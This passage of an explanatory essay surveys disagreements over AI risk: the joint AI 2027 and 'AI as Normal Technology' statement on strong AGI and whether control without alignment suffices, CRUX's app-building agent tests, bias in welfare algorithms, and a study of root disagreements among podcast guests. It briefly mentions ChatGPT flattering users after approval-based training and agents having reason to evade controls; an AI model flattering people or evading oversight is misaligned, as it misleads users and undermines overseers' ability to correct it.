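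That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the *AI 2027* writers published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or will no longer be useful. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* writers' median estimates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

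This test is clear, but it would show whether ordinary controls can contain strong AGI only once strong AGI exists, when the answer is least useful. The five writers saw this problem and said they were working on measures that could distinguish the two futures in advance.

They also identified several observations that would not favour either side. Both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and both thought AI might still fail at simple chores in 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris.

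On safety, all five agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems. They differed over what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other controls could help manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* writers accepted this for weaker systems but expected such controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the same objection to the claim that control without alignment is enough.

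Neither side has changed its position much since. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that his framework is correct unless there is a sharp break, for example because AI starts improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call alignment only one part of a broad set of defences and want more attention to society's resilience.

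Narayanan and Kapoor are also part of CRUX, a group that tests AI on long tasks in the real world. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes the group's first experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Repeating such tests on successive models could show how quickly the need for human help disappears. The tests would provide less evidence about whether controls hold, because building an app gives the agent little reason to evade them.

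### Whether the harm falls on particular groups

The laboratory evidence is thinnest on the prediction that matters most to AI ethics researchers. Schreiber and Goldstein's test includes explicit bias and discrimination among its eight categories, but it measures what a model writes, not who loses a job or a benefit because of it. The other experiments described here don't measure harm to groups.

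The welfare scandals are better evidence. The applications that the Dutch tax department ranked as riskiest came disproportionately from poorer families and people without Dutch nationality, as the institutional reading predicts. Amsterdam's case is harder to explain this way, because the direction of its model's bias reversed between the tests and the pilot while the institution stayed the same.

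A researcher could learn more by following one institution as it changes software. If the same people keep losing out under a new model, or under human caseworkers, the cause probably lies in the rules or the organisation. If the disparity disappears, the old model caused it. Either result would barely affect the misalignment reading, because it includes no claim about which groups today's systems harm.

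### Where opponents part company

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. They used the models to break each guest's argument into five kinds of premise (current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values) and to fill in premises the speaker had left unstated. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two people resolved the others.

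On extinction, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts (which made up 39% of the premises) and 11% about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

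The argument about jobs was even more about the future, with forecasts making up 48% of root disagreements. Arguments about AI companions were different. Values accounted for about a third of all the disagreements there, including those that followed from others, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as genuine. (This was the smallest of the three sets, and the excess of disagreements over values was not statistically significant.)

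Koçak and colleagues conclude that research can narrow disputes about causes and that people can revise forecasts as evidence arrives, while disputes about values and definitions need negotiation or clearer language. However, they cite an earlier project in which opposing experts, who also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, hardly converged after months of working through their differences.

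The podcast guests were also arguing about what AI will do, whereas after an incident people argue about what somebody should have done. Values probably play a larger part there. Several disputes about the incidents illustrate the difference:

| Dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did training on users' approval make ChatGPT flatter people? | Retraining the model without that signal |
| Did Google know that Gemini would draw history wrongly? | Test results from before the launch, and a record of who saw them |
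| Will ordinary controls hold for much more capable AI? | Tests on successive models, but only in part |
| Does a biased hiring tool count as misaligned? | An agreed definition |
| How much blame does OpenAI deserve for the July intrusion? | No experiment; people must choose a standard of care |

Evidence still affects how people assign blame. If OpenAI's executives received and dismissed the warning emails that employees described to The New York Times, most people would judge them more harshly than if the emails had never reached them. But two people could agree on every email, every alarm and everything the models had learned, and still disagree about whether OpenAI should be strictly liable or liable only if negligence is proved. Legislators and judges decide which rule applies.
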